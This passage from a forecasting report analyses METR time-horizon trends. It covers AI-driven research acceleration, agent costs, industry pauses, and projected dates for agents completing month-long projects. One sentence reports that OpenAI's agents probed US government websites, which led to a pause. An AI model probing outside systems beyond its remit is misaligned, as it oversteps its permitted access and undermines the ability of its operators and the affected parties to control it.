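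The report also includes weaker evidence from informal polls, in which employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with it. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into the speed of a whole company.

METR also warns that its index measures tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. Naam would say that records of everyday work show far slower progress. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration.

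If horizons had sped up as much as the index, the doubling time of about 3.7 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have fallen to about two months, or to 2.6 months with Ord's figure. The horizons of the public models that followed doubled about every 3.4 months. So either the acceleration is mostly in models that Anthropic hasn't released, or it is smaller for horizons than for the index, or the industry hasn't matched Anthropic's pace. Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but the public evidence doesn't justify applying a factor of two to METR's trend.

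### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

A stronger claim than a single doubling of the pace is that the acceleration will compound, because better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its understanding of those bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

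In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. For that to happen, both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks) have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress, while improving only capability means the same hardware has to cover more and more tasks.

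Tadepalli estimates a return for each of them, meaning the number of doublings gained when total research effort doubles. Both returns have to exceed 1, because ideas get harder to find and each round of progress has to make up for the extra effort the next one requires. He bases the capability estimate on METR's horizons and an assumption about how many research tasks there are at each length.

| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
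|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration lasted in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

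Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, and leaves out the compute for training and experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues treat as the constraint. Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI labor. They disagree over whether a large supply of automated researchers can make faster progress with the same number of experiments, for instance by choosing better ones or learning more from small ones. If they can, horizons could grow faster than compute for years. If they can't, the acceleration at Anthropic should fade once its human researchers have gained all they can from their AI assistants.

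### Costs

METR's chart shows whether an agent can complete a task but not what the attempt costs. Paying a person to do a task costs twice as much when the task takes twice as long. If the cost of running an agent rises by a factor *g* with each doubling of task length, the ratio of the agent's cost to the person's is multiplied by (*g*/2)^*n* after *n* doublings.

Suppose an agent costs a tenth as much as a person on a 40-hour task, and *g* is 3. On a work-month task, two doublings longer, the agent costs about 22% as much as the person. After nearly six doublings, they cost the same. Beyond that point, a longer horizon has no commercial value unless prices fall, so cost would limit how people use agents before it limited what agents can do.

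The costs of the large software builds don't suggest that this limit is near for well-specified work. Translating Bun, for example, cost about $4,600 in model use for each estimated work-month of human effort, compared with $16,700 for a person at $100 an hour.

Agent use is far higher in open-ended research. According to OpenAI, the median researcher's use reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile, it was $23,000 a day and had roughly doubled. Over 20 working days, the median comes to $48,000, nearly three times the cost of a person's work-month in the example. Some of that pays for many agents working in parallel on ideas the researcher later discards, so it isn't the price of one completed project.

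OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. When a separate question asked about headcount, the median was 40%. But compute used to run agents can't also be used for training. If Ord is right that much of the progress since 2024 came from using more compute to produce each answer, horizon growth could slow once companies are no longer willing to keep multiplying that compute.

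### Pauses

AI companies also slowed their own work in 2026. OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, as Axios reported in August. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September, after OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

A two-week pause is about a seventh of the recent doubling time. Even if all progress stops during a pause, the forecast slips only by the length of the pause, and in practice researchers can keep analyzing results and preparing the next run. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

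A lasting slowdown would have a larger effect, because it would lengthen every later doubling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. If every leading company halved its rate of progress, the two doublings needed for the horizon to reach a work-month would take about 14 months instead of seven. If only one company slowed down, its competitors' models would set the records on METR's chart.

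## When would month-long projects become feasible, and how have past projections fared?

At the recent pace, a public model would reach a 50% horizon of one work-month in spring 2027. If real projects are ten times harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length, models would take more than another year and a half to complete month-long projects at an 80% success rate.

### From the current horizon to a work-month

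Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours would take log₂(167 / 12), or 3.8, more doublings. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, the horizon would reach a work-month 498 days later, in June 2027. The table shows the same calculation for two other models and three other published doubling times.

| Starting point | Doublings left | 89 days each | 3.6 months each | 131 days each | 196 days each |
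|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 12 h at 50% (February 2026) | 3.8 | January 2027 | March 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra, about 40 h at 50% (September 2026) | 2.1 | March 2027 | April 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, about 4 h at 80% (spring 2026) | 5.4 | summer 2027 | late 2027 | spring 2028 | early 2029 |

The most current projections start from GPT-6 Astra. Its horizon is only two doublings short of a month-long project, so the choice of doubling time moves the date by seven months, compared with 13 months when projecting from Opus 4.6. The starting value matters more now, but Faisal reports it only as "about a work week", and METR considers an error of a factor of two common for any single model. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the projected date is the end of December 2026 if the true horizon is 80 hours and August 2027 if it is 20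 hours.

The 80% date is less certain because it depends on more than twice as many doublings. Starting from 3.1 hours instead of 4 would add about seven weeks at 131 days per doubling, so the date would still fall in spring 2028.

A model may also reach a one-month horizon well before anyone can confirm it. With TH1.1, whose longest task takes about 30 hours, METR trusted its measurements only up to 16 hours. If measuring a horizon always requires tasks about twice as long, confirming a one-month horizon would require tasks that take a person around 300 hours, or nearly two months of work.

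### Allowing for reliability and messy work

If real work shortens every horizon by a constant factor of ten, the forecast needs another 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the recent pace and 21 months at the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days. Ten is a round number within the 5- to 18-fold gap between maintainers and contractors on METR's own code.

The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra and assumes that its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, or eight hours.

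| What the agent has to complete | Doublings left | 3.6 months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long benchmark tasks at 80% | 4.4 | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| Month-long work that is ten times harder, at 50% | 5.4 | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| Month-long work that is ten times harder, at 80% | 7.7 | December 2028 | October 2030 |

Projections can also be based on OpenAI's records of its own researchers' requests instead of the benchmark. The two ways of fitting those records gave 50% horizons of 2 hours 13 minutes and 2 hours 30 minutes in October 2026, with doubling times of 5.0 and 3.5 months, respectively. At those rates, the horizon would reach one work-month in May 2029 or July 2028, not far from the dates in the table.

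At an 80% success rate, the same records give dates more than a decade apart. If the workplace horizon was 28 minutes and doubles every 3.5 months, it reaches a work-month in spring 2029. If it was 16 minutes and doubles every 19 months, the rate found by fitting each month separately, it reaches a work-month in 2041. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, no fixed penalty for messiness will produce a correct date, but the evidence for the 19-month figure is thin.

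Cotra suspects that most large software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, so a work-month may also be the wrong target. In an extreme version of this view, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the tasks. Lowering the target from 167 hours to 80 removes only about one doubling of the time horizon, so at 80% success on benchmark tasks the projected date moves from December 2027 to September 2027. The difference is much larger for longer projects, since a one-year project would become feasible at about the same time as a one-month project.

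Cotra doubts that dividing a long project among agents will fully work. She guesses that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers with no sense of the whole might itself be a two-month task. An agent team would then need a two-month horizon for the planning. That is about 1.6 doublings short of the horizon needed to do the whole project as one task, so agents would reach it six months sooner at the recent pace.

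### The published dates

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) projected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. GPT-6 Astra's successors would take until late 2028 to reach it only if the two remaining doublings took about a year each, three and a half times as long as recent ones. The projected range is therefore probably too late for a one-month horizon. It roughly matches the dates in the table above for 80% success on work ten times harder, but this is a coincidence, since Kwa and colleagues made no such adjustment.

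The compute model of Whitfill and colleagues gives 2033, which now looks very late.

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) study whether organizations will build software with agents instead of buying it. They find that task-completion horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Extending that trend from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon gives a date of May 2027 for month-long projects. They call their projections "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching".

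*AI 2027* gave the earliest date. According to Naam, a chart its authors published in 2025 had agents completing tasks of several months by about November 2026 in its fast scenario, and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027. Even two work-months is about eight times GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon, so the chart was at least three doublings too high. The authors have since revised their forecasts.

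### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions about horizons in 2025 and 2026 can already be compared with results.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doublings from o3 (2025) | 9.5 h in September 2026 | about 40 h | too slow |
| *AI 2027*, superexponential line (2025) | 4 h at 80% by the end of 2025 | 42 min | too fast |
| Poll of METR staff (late 2025) | median a little over 20 h by the end of 2026 | about 40 h in September | too slow |
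| Cotra (January 2026) | median 24 h by the end of 2026 | about 40 h in September | too slow |
| 131-day doublings from Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 37 h in September 2026 | about 40 h | small |
| Cotra (March 2026) | over 100 h by the end of 2026 | about 40 h in September | probably too fast |

The rows for o3 and Opus 4.6 are projections from those models' horizons at growth rates METR published. The seven-month trend was two doublings too low after less than a year and a half. The 131-day rate, which METR published before it had measured Opus 4.6, came within 10% of the measured horizon. METR's other two rates from January 2026 were further off. Starting from Opus 4.6, the 89-day rate predicts 62 hours for September, and the 196-day rate predicts 25 hours.

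Commenters noticed the *AI 2027* error early. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, someone replying to tdo on LessWrong pointed out that the scenario's superexponential line put the horizon at four hours by the end of that year. Another reply noted that the scenario also forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, while the best model so far had scored about 75%.

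The horizon forecast missed by a factor of nearly six at the end of 2025, but the miss was small in calendar time. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in spring 2026, a few months late. When growth is this fast, a delay of a few months produces a large error in hours. The forecast curve keeps steepening, so it will pull ahead of the results again unless actual growth accelerates too. By November, the gap had widened to several doublings.

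Second Thoughts had seen the original METR study in a similar light in 2025, as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

METR's own staff were too cautious. In an informal poll near the end of 2025, ten to twelve of them estimated how long the longest horizon would be by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. The longest published horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes, so their implied median of a little over 20 hours required a doubling about every four and a half months. One reader objected that this was far above the trend. GPT-6 Astra apparently passed both thresholds by September. One event can't show that a 29% probability was wrong, but the median was too low. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable number, because it had so few tasks longer than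 eight hours, but TH2 arrived in time for it to do so.

Cotra's published reasoning shows where her January forecast went wrong. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. At the long-run rate of a little under two doublings a year, the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. That median implies a doubling about every six months, so she allowed for only a small part of the acceleration.

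Within weeks, METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra, a model released at the end of December would have a horizon of about 84 hours, and horizons would reach 100 hours about a month later than her revised forecast.

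All of the results for September 2026 depend on the same rounded figure of 40 hours. If the real figure were 20 hours, Cotra's January median would have been about right for that date, and the poll's 32-hour threshold would not yet have been reached. A change of task suite also adds an unknown offset. METR's March correction has a smaller effect. Forecasts that started from uncorrected values would be slightly lower on today's scale, which makes Cotra's January error a little larger.

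### Four events with different dates

A model reaches a one-month horizon when it scores 50% on month-long benchmark tasks. Discussions of the forecast often treat this as the date when AI takes over month-long projects, but it is a different event from agents reliably completing real month-long projects, companies routinely handing such projects to agents, or the work no longer needing people.

METR's trend line directly projects a date only for the benchmark score, and a model can score well while still completing tasks unreliably. According to Cotra, METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. A model with a similar record on month-long projects might produce something usable for most of them after repeated attempts, but would complete only about a fifth reliably.

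Reliable completion also requires someone to recognize a correct result. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found that one of its calculations was physically invalid, although the code had passed its numerical tests. On a month-long project, weeks of later work could depend on such an error. Malo and colleagues also cite SaaSBench, a business software benchmark on which agents still struggle to configure systems and connect them to one another.

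Routine use can start years before reliable completion. OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily, although the agents fail most four-to-eight-hour jobs without help.

Automation can also start years after month-long projects become feasible. Malo and colleagues list what an organization pays for if it builds a program instead of buying one: implementation, verification, moving its data and users over, hosting, maintenance, and the expected cost of failures. A longer horizon lowers the cost of implementation, but whether it lowers the other costs is an open question.

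Suppose implementing a program takes a person one month and costs $16,700. Checking it costs $8,000, moving to it $5,000, hosting and maintaining it for two years $36,000, and likely failures $5,000, for a total of $70,700. If an agent implements it for $4,600, the rate in the Bun port, implementation becomes 72% cheaper, but the total falls only 17%, to $58,600. Buying from a vendor that charges $50,000 for the same two years would still be cheaper.

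The market data that Malo and colleagues collected are consistent with such a lag. Measures of agent ability and of new public software rose sharply around early 2025, but purchased software still gained a larger share of US investment, and installations of the commercial products the team tracked increased. For one suite of applications, developers produced 12 repositories in 12 days, but nobody has verified that the programs are complete or reliable. The best evidence of changing habits is a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much those organizations would have spent, or whether the replacements worked.

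Automation is the furthest of the four from what METR measures. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, and the same applies at 167 hours. If a person spends three days specifying and reviewing a 167-hour project that an agent completes, the agent has removed 86% of the labor, but the project still needs that person.

OpenAI's staff are further along in using agents than almost anyone, but the company still describes humans as "a core part of the AI research loop". As agent use surged there, the documented workweeks that researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other work.
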